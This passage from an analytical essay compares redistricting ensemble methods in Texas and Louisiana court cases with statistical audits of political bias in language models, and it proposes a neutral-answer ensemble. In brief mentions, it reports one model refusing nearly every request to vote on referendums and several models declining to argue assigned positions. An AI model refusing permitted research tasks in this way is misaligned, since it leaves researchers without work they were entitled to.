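He also had good grounds for his argument about precincts. Duchin had pointed out that the new map split 291 voting precincts, while the 2021 map had split 205 when Texas adopted it. The legislature's election data spreads each precinct's votes across its census blocks in proportion to population, so it gives a partisan mapmaker no reason to split a precinct, whereas racial data differs from block to block. Duchin acknowledged that this argument assumed the mapmakers had used the legislature's data, and Kincaid testified that he also had commercial data on partisanship below the precinct level. Brown did not believe much of Kincaid's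 testimony, but if this part was true, the splits are weak evidence of motive.

### Why the ensemble did not count as an alternative map

Challengers in a racial gerrymandering case can try to draw a map that meets the legislature's political goals just as well but has a better racial balance. Such a map shows that politics alone did not require the lines the legislature chose. *Alexander* nearly requires challengers to offer one. If they don't, judges should infer that they couldn't, and this will often decide the case unless there is direct evidence of intent. The Court said that any expert with a computer can "easily churn out" maps to order. A year earlier, in *Milligan*, it had quoted the view that only a few researchers could run simulations, though sampling millions of maps is harder than drawing one suitable map.

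Brown explained that none of Duchin's 40,000 maps counted as an alternative map for the Texas challengers because none was in evidence. The court had seen only charts of the maps' racial makeup. Brown also did not accept a map that one of the challengers' lawyers made by adjusting districts in mapping software for several hours while questioning the State's expert. He still excused the lack of an alternative map because the challengers had direct evidence and little time to prepare, and he thought Duchin's results made it likely that they could produce a proper one for trial.

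On 4 December 2025, the Supreme Court suspended Brown's order in *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* (2025), leaving Texas free to use its map in 2026. The Court said Brown had probably made two serious errors. He had read ambiguous evidence against the legislature instead of presuming its good faith, and he had not given enough weight to the challengers' failure to produce an alternative map. The Court also said he had intervened too close to an election. Justice Alito wrote in a concurrence that the experts could easily have made an alternative map if one was possible. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, cited Duchin's tens of thousands of maps as confirmation of the other evidence. The Court reversed Brown's order in April 2026.

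One alternative map could outweigh an ensemble of 40,000 because they are evidence of different things. An ensemble shows what usually happens under its criteria, while an alternative map shows that a particular combination of results is possible. The other side can also check that map to see which incumbents would lose and how well Trump would do in each district. Duchin's ensemble would also have proved that the combination was possible if even one of its plans met every Texas goal. But her filters did not cover all of them, and nobody could check the plans because they were not in evidence.

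The plans were also not ready to use. Her program let district populations vary by 1%, or about 7,700 people in Texas, while the official districts differ by at most one person. Still, the gap was small. Because each cluster covers the same land as the State's own districts, an expert could have taken one filtered plan from each cluster, left the other 12 districts alone and evened out the populations to produce a complete map of Texas. Whether that map would have satisfied the Court depends on the 60% question.

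The alternative-map rule also has a weakness, because a court that sees only one alternative map cannot tell whether the legislature's choice was unusual. So many maps are possible that a skilled mapmaker may find one with a better racial balance even if nearly every map that meets the State's goals looks like the official one.

### *Louisiana v. Callais*

Louisiana has six congressional districts, and about a third of its people are Black. In 2022 a federal judge found that a map with one majority-Black district probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The legislature drew a new map with two, and a different group of voters challenged it as a racial gerrymander. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for those voters. Alito wrote for the majority that Section 2 had never required the second district, and that Louisiana therefore had no sufficient reason to draw it by race.

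To reach this conclusion, he had to explain what it means for minority voters to have "less opportunity" than others. He used the example of a mapmaker's computer program. The program needs the number of districts and a limit on how much their populations can differ. The legislature can then add and rank any other permissible criteria, including compactness, keeping counties whole, protecting incumbents and helping a political party. On his account, a voter's opportunity is whatever results when the State applies these criteria, and minority voters are entitled to "nothing less and nothing more".

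Alito comes close to describing a null distribution. He considers what an algorithm with stated rules would produce, and he compares minority voters with voters chosen at random. He writes that if a State's program yielded "numerous maps" with majority-minority districts and the State rejected all of them without a legitimate reason, that would be strong evidence of a racial motive.

However, the opinion does not say how the program should weight the permitted maps, or how rare a result must be before it counts against the State. The right measure is the share of maps with a given feature, not whether such maps are "numerous," because an expert could make almost any kind of map numerous by running the program for longer. If one map in 10,000 has the feature, a sample of 40,000 will contain about four such maps and a sample of two million about 200.

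The opinion relies more on single maps. Challengers who offer an example map under Section 2 must now draw it without using race as a criterion, and the map must achieve all the State's legitimate goals as well as the official map does.

A race-blind ensemble meets the condition on race by design, so the ruling gives challengers a new reason to use one. It is less clear whether they may then search the ensemble for the plan with the most majority-Black districts. In dissent, Kagan complained that the majority had not explained what it means to "use" race.

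The other condition lets the mapmaker choose the baseline. A State's goals can include a certain division of seats between the parties, or a specific margin of victory for certain incumbents. The Louisiana challengers' maps left every incumbent in his or her own district, but their preferred map put Representative Julia Letlow, a Republican, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans. Alito wrote that an incumbent who will lose is not protected. An expert who filters an ensemble only by whether incumbents share districts, as Duchin did in Texas, would not meet this standard.

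### Kagan's circular district

Kagan tested the new baseline on an imaginary state with six districts. One is a round county in the middle, where 90% of residents are Black and most are Democrats. The other five are 90% white and mostly Republican. The legislature cuts the county into six slices and joins each to a piece of the surrounding area. If the slices are equal, every new district is at most 23% Black, and Black voters can no longer elect the candidates they prefer.

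Before *Callais*, this was a clear violation of Section 2. The old district alone proved that Black voters could form a majority in a compact area. Now the State can say that it wanted six safe Republican seats. The challengers' map must then also have six, and no map that keeps the circle intact does. Kagan called this "an automatic political-gerrymandering defense".

An ensemble would have the same problem. As with Utah's filter, requiring six Republican seats would remove every map that left the circle intact, so the official map would look typical.

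The majority answered that federal law after *Rucho* allows a legislature to pursue partisan advantage, so a baseline that leaves this goal out would penalise the State for something lawful. It would also let Democrats present a partisan complaint as a racial one. This is right if the question is whether the legislature acted because of race, and the same reasoning made partisanship a necessary criterion in *Alexander*.

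Kagan replied that the test under Section 2 is whether Black voters have less opportunity, so adding the State's partisan aims to the baseline hides the effect that the law is supposed to measure. Congress had rejected an intent test in 1982 because legislatures can nearly always find another reason for what they did. She also argued that partisanship was only one of many possible excuses. A State could say it wanted to protect a particular incumbent, keep a district competitive or preserve the district's existing core, and choose whichever goal the challengers' map could not meet.

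The *Callais* majority said its ruling was consistent with *Milligan* because *Milligan* had only refused to make Alabama's benchmark compulsory, and Alabama had not claimed a partisan aim. Kagan thought the ruling and Alabama's benchmark rested on the same logic, because both excuse a map that race-neutral reasons can explain. Her argument is stronger, since Alabama wanted to compare its map with what a race-blind process would produce, and *Callais* makes much the same comparison after adding the State's political goals to that process.

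Alito refers to the State's aims "in drawing a map", which suggests that a goal invented for the lawsuit should not count. But he gives no test for when a goal was adopted, and a legislature that has not written down its goals can wait to see the challengers' map before describing them.

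## Audits that compare a model with a spread of answers

The justices in *Callais* disagreed about which aims belong in a baseline, but both sides had in mind maps drawn under stated rules. Some auditors of language models also compare a model with a spread of answers instead of a midpoint, but they take the spread from survey respondents, members of parliament, random guessing or the models themselves. None of these sources follows rules written to be neutral, so a model that differs from one of them may or may not be slanted.

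### The American public

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to thousands of Americans. They gave each question to nine models and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option, leaving out refusals. They compared these probabilities with the percentage of respondents who chose each option, both overall and in 60 demographic groups.

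Survey options usually have an order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so a near miss should count for less than a far one. The researchers therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one set of percentages into the other. Moving everyone by one option costs 1. With N options, the distance WD is at most N − 1, so the score for a question is

1 − WD/(N − 1)

A model's representativeness is its average score across the questions, where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose the public splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four options.

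| Way of answering | Distance from the public | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular option | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the second most popular option | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Any of the four at random, 25% each | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Each citizen gives one answer, so no citizen could score above 0.73 on this question, and random guessing would score higher than any of them. A model does well on this measure by being as divided as a population, which is an odd standard for a single speaker.

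All nine models matched the public less well than any of the 60 groups did. For most models, the gap with the public was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained only on internet text came closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback were closer to liberals and people with high incomes. One of these, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives. It usually put more than 99% of the probability on one option, such as approval of Joe Biden, so it matched Democrats poorly even when it gave their majority view.

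Pew's respondents are representative of Americans, but not necessarily neutral. An auditor who rejects the hypothesis that a model's answers have the same spread as theirs has shown only that the model does not reproduce the American public's range of opinion in the same proportions. Santurkar and colleagues call their measure a probe and warn developers not to optimise it blindly, since matching the public exactly may be undesirable. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar repeated the warning but also said that models should be closer to public opinion.

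The random guesser's advantage mattered in practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 census questions to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models tended to favour certain labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, models without further tuning gave almost equal probability to every option on every question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but on 19 of the 25 questions it was at least as close to an even split as to the census.

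They found a related pattern in Pew's questions. Models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to an even split, such as moderates and people with low incomes. People over 65, whom OpinionQA had identified as badly represented, were among the furthest from an even split. This explains part of OpinionQA's results without considering whose writing the models had learned from. But Santurkar and colleagues had also repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, and all these models are now old.

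Later papers take the same general approach. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies the representativeness score to public opinion in Asia. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses the Pew panel again and measures how well models reproduce the full range of opinion within a group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which uses the World Values Survey, warns against treating a high score as genuine alignment.

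### Members of parliament

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared 66 models with 184 members of the Swiss National Council, the lower house of parliament. The members had all completed Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler used 67 of its questions to place the politicians on a two-dimensional map, where people with similar answers are close together, and then added the models.

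The models formed a tight cluster to the left of parliament's average position. A permutation test gave p = 0.0002, so the models do not look like a random draw from parliament. An outlier test would instead check whether any one model would be unusual among the members. The models' average was nearest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte, two centrist Swiss parties, and individual models fell between the Social Democrats and Die Mitte. On that evidence, most models' positions would not be unusual for an elected member. Barmettler also reports a left-right gap of 3.64 standard deviations, but this is measured against the spread among the models, which is narrower than the spread within four of the six parties.

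Parliament is a representative reference, but its average position shifts with each election. The right-wing Swiss People's Party had 58 of the 184 members, and a worse result for that party would have put the average further left.

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time. The other eight had agreed most with the left and least with the right on the questionnaire, but in the referendums the majority agreed most with centre parties. The models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than their agreement with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, and 22 points lower in the referendums. Barmettler concludes that the left lean does not persist when models vote on concrete proposals.

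Part of the change may come from a tendency to vote no. Grok 4.20 voted yes in three of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large in eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will disagree with them even if it is not right-wing. The other six models voted yes 45% to 65% of the time, so this tendency does not explain their results.

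Memorisation might explain some of these findings. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 98% of the referendums, and its training data could have included most of the results. Barmettler argues that memorised results would not determine which party a model agrees with. But memorising them would make a model agree more with the parties that usually win, which in Switzerland tend to be in the centre. The models Barmettler could check did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release, though there were few such votes.

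Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, also used real decisions but did find a left lean. They asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions and compared their votes with each party's. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. The models were mostly small or old, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and the prompts included only what each motion demanded, not the reasons for it. This result does not refute Barmettler's, because the models and prompts were so different.

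Chen and colleagues used every motion from a given period, so they could not pick questions that suited a conclusion. Instead, the parties that proposed the motions in effect chose the questions. If left-wing parties vote for more of the motions, a model that approves everything will look left-wing.

Their other test avoids this problem by attributing the same motion to each party in turn and comparing the model's vote with its vote when the prompt named no party. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini supported motions less often when they carried a right-wing party's name. A statistically significant difference would show that a model reacts to parties as well as to proposals, which is more direct evidence of partisan treatment than a high rate of agreement with any party.

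### Random guessing

*Navigating the digital spectrum* uses chance as a reference for the Political Compass Test. The study samples 300 ways of giving the test to each version of eight small and medium-sized models, varying the language, instructions, order of options and other details. The order of options strongly affects scores. A program that always picks the first option in the standard order scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks strongly authoritarian. Averaged over four arrangements of the options and their labels, the same program scores zero on both axes, as random guessing does on average. A program that always agrees can still have a nonzero average.

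One random set of answers can score well away from the origin. According to the study, scores from random answers have a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 5% of random guessers would score above 3.9 or below −3.9 on the economic axis. An economic score of −3 from a single test is therefore weak evidence that a model has responded to the statements at all, let alone that it is left-wing.

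A score near zero also does not necessarily mean that a model is moderate. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the origin even when the prompt told it to play a committed partisan. In every role, about 50% of its most likely answers pointed in the expected political direction, which is the rate expected by chance, so its position was not evidence of moderate politics. Telling the much larger Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist made its answers on economic statements milder but not much more balanced. Compared with having no assigned role, the share of "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%.

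Random guessing is neither neutral nor representative. Rejecting the hypothesis that a model guesses at random shows that it responds to what the statements mean, as any competent respondent should.

A model can differ from the public, parliament and chance without being slanted. Suppose most voters and most members of parliament believe crime has risen, but reliable figures show it has fallen. A model that consistently reports the fall will differ from all three. A slanted model can also match all three. In a country whose voters and parliament are evenly divided, it could reproduce the public's percentages on every question and average out to the origin. But when asked for an essay, it could cite evidence for only one side, and none of these comparisons would detect that because they score only the option a model picks.

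### The models' own neutral passages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) examined free text instead. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 in all. They converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a simple classifier to separate the passages in favour from those against. They used the classifier to place the neutral passages between the two, and they call the average position of these passages the neutral point.

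Of the total variance in the neutral point, 88% was among passages with the same model, language and topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this variation to the wording of the prompts, because it was just as large at a temperature of zero. The other 12% was systematic. The prompting language, mostly in combination with the topic, accounted for 62% of that systematic part, the topic alone for 26%, and everything involving the choice of model for 12%. Language therefore explains about 7% of the total variance, and the choice of model between 1% and 2%.

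To see whether the models shared a pattern, the researchers predicted each model's neutral points from the average of the other ten. The correlation averaged 0.61. They also shuffled the language labels 500 times to see how well the prediction would work by chance. The p-value was at most 0.002 for every model, which is as low as 500 shuffles allow. This shows that the models' neutral points shift in similar ways when the language changes, but not which language gets the fairest passages. All the models received the same translated phrases, so the translations may have caused part of the pattern.

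These passages are neutral only in that the prompt used words such as "about" or "regarding" instead of "supporting" or "opposing". The ends of the scale are the model's own arguments, so if the model argues one side weakly, the middle of the scale is not a fair position. In a separate check, a grading model rated 14.5% of the pairs of opposing passages as uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. The passage in favour had the advantage 11.5 times as often as the passage against. Pooling neutral answers from several models into one ensemble would keep any tilt the models share.

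### Shuffled labels and random edits

A permutation test makes its null distribution by shuffling the data under test. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) describes an influential example, the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues proposed in 2017. It applies to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two words are. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers, as opposed to words about family. Each name gets a score:

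average similarity to the career words − average similarity to the family words

The researcher compares the scores of the two sets of names, then pools the names and splits them into two equal groups in every possible way. With four names in each set, there are 70 splits. The p-value is the share of splits with a bigger difference than the original. A low value means the gap between these men's and women's names is larger than an arbitrary split would usually produce.

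The result depends on the word lists. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that a researcher can choose gendered words that make a target word look male-biased or female-biased, with highly significant results. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) adds that the test can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove that there is none. Researchers also choose the null. Instead of reshuffling the names, *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) keeps them fixed and applies 10,000 random rotations to the word embeddings. Rejecting that null shows that names and words line up more closely than they would if their relative orientation were random.

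The choice of null hypothesis can change whether an audit finds bias. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a setting where a test whose null hypothesis is no difference between groups is likely to find a classifier biased, but a permutation test is not likely to. The study concludes that the right null hypothesis depends on the user's preference.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a permutation test for whole answers. An auditor collects equal numbers of answers to a prompt and to an altered version of it. Software measures how similar in meaning the original answers are to one another and to the answers from the altered prompt. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two new groups and calculates a Monte Carlo p-value. A low p-value shows that the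 alteration changed the meaning of the answers, while a high one shows only that this measure of similarity did not detect a change.

A low p-value is not enough to show political slant. An essay for Democratic healthcare policy should differ in meaning from an essay for the Republican alternative, so even a perfectly fair model would produce a low p-value. The test is better suited to changes that should make no difference.

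Törnberg and Schimmel used a permutation test to check whether the asker's stated politics changed models' answers. They measured how far each model's answers were from those of Democrats, then swapped the labels "conservative" and "progressive" in all 64 possible ways across their six models. With so few models, the p-value cannot fall below 2/64, or about 0.03. The answers given without a stated identity cancel out in their formula, so rejecting the null shows only that conservative and progressive askers get different answers. The evidence that the models move further for conservatives comes from the size of the shifts.

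An auditor may also want to know how much answers change after an edit with no political meaning. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares targeted edits of a case against 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. If the targeted edits change a model's decision more often than the random ones do, the model is reacting to the edited feature and not just to any change in the text. An auditor would still have to argue that the feature should not affect the decision.

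### The range of views a model will voice

The Overton window is the range of political ideas that a society considers acceptable to express. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) measured the equivalent range in 27 models. Each model wrote essays on the Political Compass statements, first with no assigned role and then in eight extreme roles, such as a left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the stance of each essay. The researchers then calculated how much of the compass each model's positions enclosed.

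| Model | Economic score with no role | Social score with no role | Share of the compass covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | +1.2 | 1.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the closest of these four models to the centre, so an audit based on the midpoint would rate it the least biased. It also had by far the narrowest range of positions. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned left by default but could argue for many other positions when asked. It might therefore be better for users who want the opposing case, though they would get left-leaning answers if they never asked for it.

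A narrow range can mean that a model refuses to express certain views or that it is bad at playing roles. Some roles seem to be hard for many models. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi found that most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, when the models other than the smallest played a left-wing authoritarian, they gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic statements but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones.

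Azzopardi and Moshfeghi do not test a null hypothesis, because the window shows the range of positions a model will express but gives no baseline for how often it should express them. They acknowledge that more sampling could have produced density estimates. Even those estimates would describe the model's own output under extreme instructions. In redistricting terms, the window is like a collection of the most extreme maps that one mapmaker is willing to draw, with no target distribution to show which maps are typical under neutral rules.

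## How an ensemble of neutral answers could be built

All of these audits lack a target distribution. To supply one, an auditor would have to write rules for an acceptable answer, produce many answers that meet them, and specify how likely each answer should be. No published audit appears to have applied the whole redistricting method to a language model, so any design for such an audit is still a proposal.

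Some studies come close to using a sampled neutral baseline. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares results with an even split, such as 20% for each of five political leanings in the European Union. The test allows for random variation, but its centre is a midpoint. *MillStone* (2025) draws arguments at random from lists that people wrote for and against a position. An ensemble could use draws like these as its baseline, but *MillStone* puts them in the prompt to test how they affect a model's answers.

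A full audit would have four steps:

1. Write criteria for an acceptable answer that do not mention which side gains.
2. Choose a sampler and use it to produce many answers that meet the criteria.
3. Score these answers and the model's answer in the same way, without telling the scorer which is which.
4. Find the model's percentile rank in the ensemble.

### Written criteria

For a question about capital punishment, the criteria might require every factual claim to match a reliable source, every point to bear on the question, every statistic to have a citation, and the answer to be 150 to 200 words long. Someone can check all of this without counting the points on each side. The details of the criteria can still introduce political bias, for example if the list of reliable sources leaves out one side's research institutes.

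Wikipedia's rule that articles must have a neutral point of view is a well-known example of written criteria. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, adapted it for an audit of Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. They asked four language models to rate articles about 1,394 politicians in both encyclopedias, on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". The prompt defined a neutral article by eight requirements:

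- present all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally
- avoid taking sides
- use factual language that does not try to persuade
- distinguish facts from opinions
- avoid exaggerating fringe views
- avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts
- avoid judgemental language
- keep an even, impartial tone

Most of these could be used directly as criteria for an ensemble. Proportion is the exception, because the auditor is trying to find out how much space each side would get under neutral rules. Fixing that share in advance builds the answer into the baseline, as Utah's filter did.

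The audit also shows that such rules can do little to constrain a model's ratings. Given the same eight requirements, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. Vlahos and colleagues then deleted the definition from the prompt and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, and 86.25% of the ratings stayed the same. They take this as evidence that using Wikipedia's definition had not biased the results in Wikipedia's favour. It also suggests that the definition had little effect on the ratings, either because the models already knew Wikipedia's rule or because each applied its own idea of neutrality.

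An ensemble needs criteria that two people would apply in the same way. "Avoid judgemental language" is too vague, but a checker can test for "no words of praise or blame outside quotations".

### Who could set the criteria

State law supplies many of the criteria for maps. The nearest equivalent for language models in the United States is a set of rules for the AI that federal agencies buy. President Trump issued an executive order on the subject in July 2025. That December, the director of the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to carry it out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

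Agencies must write two principles into their contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

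Truth-seeking would work as a criterion for an ensemble. Ideological neutrality is harder to use, partly because it concerns what developers intended, and an outlier is at most indirect evidence of intent. Vought's memo also sets no measure of bias and no baseline. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of their own bias tests, and Vought gives the example of a test with pairs of political prompts. Such tests usually count equal treatment of both prompts as neutral. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

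The order also singles out one side by forbidding models to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) observes that the order's definition of bias points toward the government's own position on contentious issues. Vought's memo omits the DEI example, but the order invites the same suspicion of partisanship as would a districting law whose only example of an unfair map was a Democratic one.

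Agencies have since taken different approaches. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff that agencies must enforce both principles. In its memo of 20 October, the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and, as Harper reports, provided contract templates that each part of the department can adapt.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened its AI contract clause after Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions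 accurately.

The government may still test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. A vendor cannot check its model in advance against unnamed factors. The clause took effect on 19 October, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. There are now federal rules against political bias in purchased models, but they do not define a neutral answer for auditors.

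The companies have their own criteria, such as OpenAI's list of faults and Anthropic's paired test, which Anthropic published hoping that developers would share a standard. But a company that writes the test for its own product has a stake in the result, as Utah's legislators did when they passed a test and a map on the same day.

A body like Colorado's districting commissions would be more credible. Its members could publish the criteria before anyone saw a model's answers, and neither party could write the criteria alone. It would have no legal power over what a chatbot writes. If its members could not agree on a criterion, the auditor could build one ensemble with it and one without it, as researchers do for district maps.

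### People, models and swapped labels

Criteria only say which answers are acceptable. The auditor also needs a source of answers other than public opinion, which is not necessarily neutral.

One option is to hire equal numbers of writers from both parties and keep every answer that meets the criteria. People's arguments vary much more than models' do. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with essays by five language models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, versus 3.4% of the models'.

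When an auditor hires writers, the auditor's recruitment choices determine the target distribution. Recruiting equal numbers from each party builds in one midpoint, and recruiting in proportion to party membership builds in another. In the New York Times debates with two clear sides, 49.7% of the human essays supported the proposition and 43.1% opposed it, but the newspaper had invited the writers, so this near balance may reflect its editors' choices. About three-quarters of these essays also took a strong stance, so partisans might find it difficult to write the kind of answer a chatbot should give.

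Having several companies' models answer under the same criteria would be much cheaper, but this ensemble would probably be too narrow. All five models gave answers with the same cautious position on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop chasing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers took a similar position. In an ensemble this narrow, a reasonable answer could be an outlier just for being original.

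The ensemble could also lean to one side. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the ordinary answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all got more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side. If telling the models to be neutral removed only part of that lean, a left-leaning model would look typical among the others.

Asking for variety helps only partly. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model produced about half of the distinct main arguments people had made, and all five models together produced 73.9%. The combined set included nearly every argument that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. The new instruction also cut the share of essays supporting the proposition from 56.1% to 49.6%. The prompt's wording therefore partly determines the target distribution,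 and the auditor has no obvious rule for choosing that wording.

An auditor can avoid the need for outside answers by running a permutation test, which shuffles the party labels on a model's own replies to matched Democratic and Republican prompts. Törnberg and Schimmel did something similar with 2,910 combinations of model and survey question. For each one, they measured the difference between the replies to a conservative asker and to a progressive one, then randomly reversed the signs of these differences. In 10,000 rounds, the average difference after these reversals never exceeded the original average.

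Random sign changes make positive and negative differences equally likely, so this null distribution is always centred on zero. The method keeps equal treatment as the midpoint and adds a spread around it, which could give paired tests the limit on acceptable differences that they lack. But it cannot show whether the two sides deserve equal treatment. It also needs labels to swap, which a plain question about capital punishment does not have.

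Random edits are another way to measure the spread, but the cut-off needs to be chosen carefully. *When Names Change Verdicts* counts the cases in which a targeted edit changes a model's decision and at least some of 20 random edits do not. It treats a share above 55% as confirmation of systematic bias. By that rule, a targeted edit that changed 40% of decisions would not confirm bias, even if the random edits changed none.

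### Drawing five points from a pool of twenty

The remaining sampler draws at random from a pool of arguments that people have checked. Suppose a panel collects arguments about abolishing capital punishment, removes those that are false or irrelevant, and merges duplicates. It ends up with 12 points for abolition and eight against. An answer has room for five. If every set of five is equally likely, the chance that exactly k of them favour abolition is

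P(k) = C(12, k) × C(8, 5 − k) / C(20, 5)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible sets, few enough for a computer to list, so the auditor needs nothing as elaborate as ReCom. The table compares this pool with one that has ten points on each side.

| Points for and against abolition | Share of draws, 12–8 pool | Share of draws, 10–10 pool |
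|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 4–1 | 25.5% | 13.5% |
| 3–2 | 39.7% | 34.8% |
| 2–3 | 23.8% | 34.8% |
| 1–4 | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| 0–5 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The two one-sided answers score the same against a midpoint of equal space, since each is 2.5 points from an even split. With the 12–8 pool, however, 792 sets contain only points for abolition and 56 contain only points against it, so an answer entirely for abolition is about 14 times as likely under the neutral rule as one entirely against it. With the 10–10 pool, the two answers are equally rare.

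The chatbot's answer at the start, with three points for abolition and two against, is the most likely result from the 12–8 pool and ties for most likely from the 10–10 pool. That makes it typical, but not necessarily fair. *Spanning Trees and Redistricting* (2022) draws the same distinction for district maps.

Anyone can inspect the target distribution, but the verdict depends on the composition of the pool. Suppose someone splits two of the eight points against abolition into two points each. The pool now has 12 points for abolition and 10 against, and the chance of drawing five points that all favor abolition falls from 5.1% to 3.0%. With a 5% cut-off, the same answer would change from acceptable to suspicious, even though nobody had added a new idea.

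A clear rule for merging points would limit this problem. Kim and colleagues had a language model label each pair of arguments as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. When two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs, they agreed well on whether the arguments overlapped substantially, with a kappa of 0.80 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed less often on the exact label, with a kappa of 0.61. Borderline pairs would therefore cause disputes, and an auditor could check whether the verdict is the same when those pairs are merged as when they are counted separately.

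Sampling the points with equal probability also treats them as equally good. A careful writer would include the strongest ones more often and choose points that fit together. The auditor could give stronger points more weight, as researchers do with compact districts, but people on each side would probably disagree about which points are strong.

Another problem is that an answer with five points for abolition and none against passes at the 5% level. The auditor could require at least one point from each side. That rule doesn't favour either side, but it brings back the Washington Post's definition of balance, under which an answer about wars of conquest would have to include an argument for them.

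### Testing a hundred answers together

An auditor can detect a slant across many answers even if it is too small to show in one. The auditor asks the model a range of questions, builds an ensemble for each, and records the percentile rank of the model's answer within it. Every scale must run in the same political direction, so that a higher rank always means further left.

If the model's answers were random draws from the ensembles, their ranks would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 1/√12, or about 0.289. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.289/√100, or about 0.029. If the model's average rank is 0.60, then

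z = (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.0289 ≈ 3.5

An average this far from 0.5 in either direction would occur about once in 2,000 audits of a source that drew from the ensembles.

A model's average rank can show a slant even when no single answer is an outlier. Suppose each of the 100 questions has a pool of 12 left-wing and 8 right-wing points, and the model makes three left-wing points on 68 questions and four on the other 32. Its average rank is 0.60. Three or four left-wing points would be unremarkable on any one question, but a neutral source would make two or fewer on about 30 of the 100, and this model never does.

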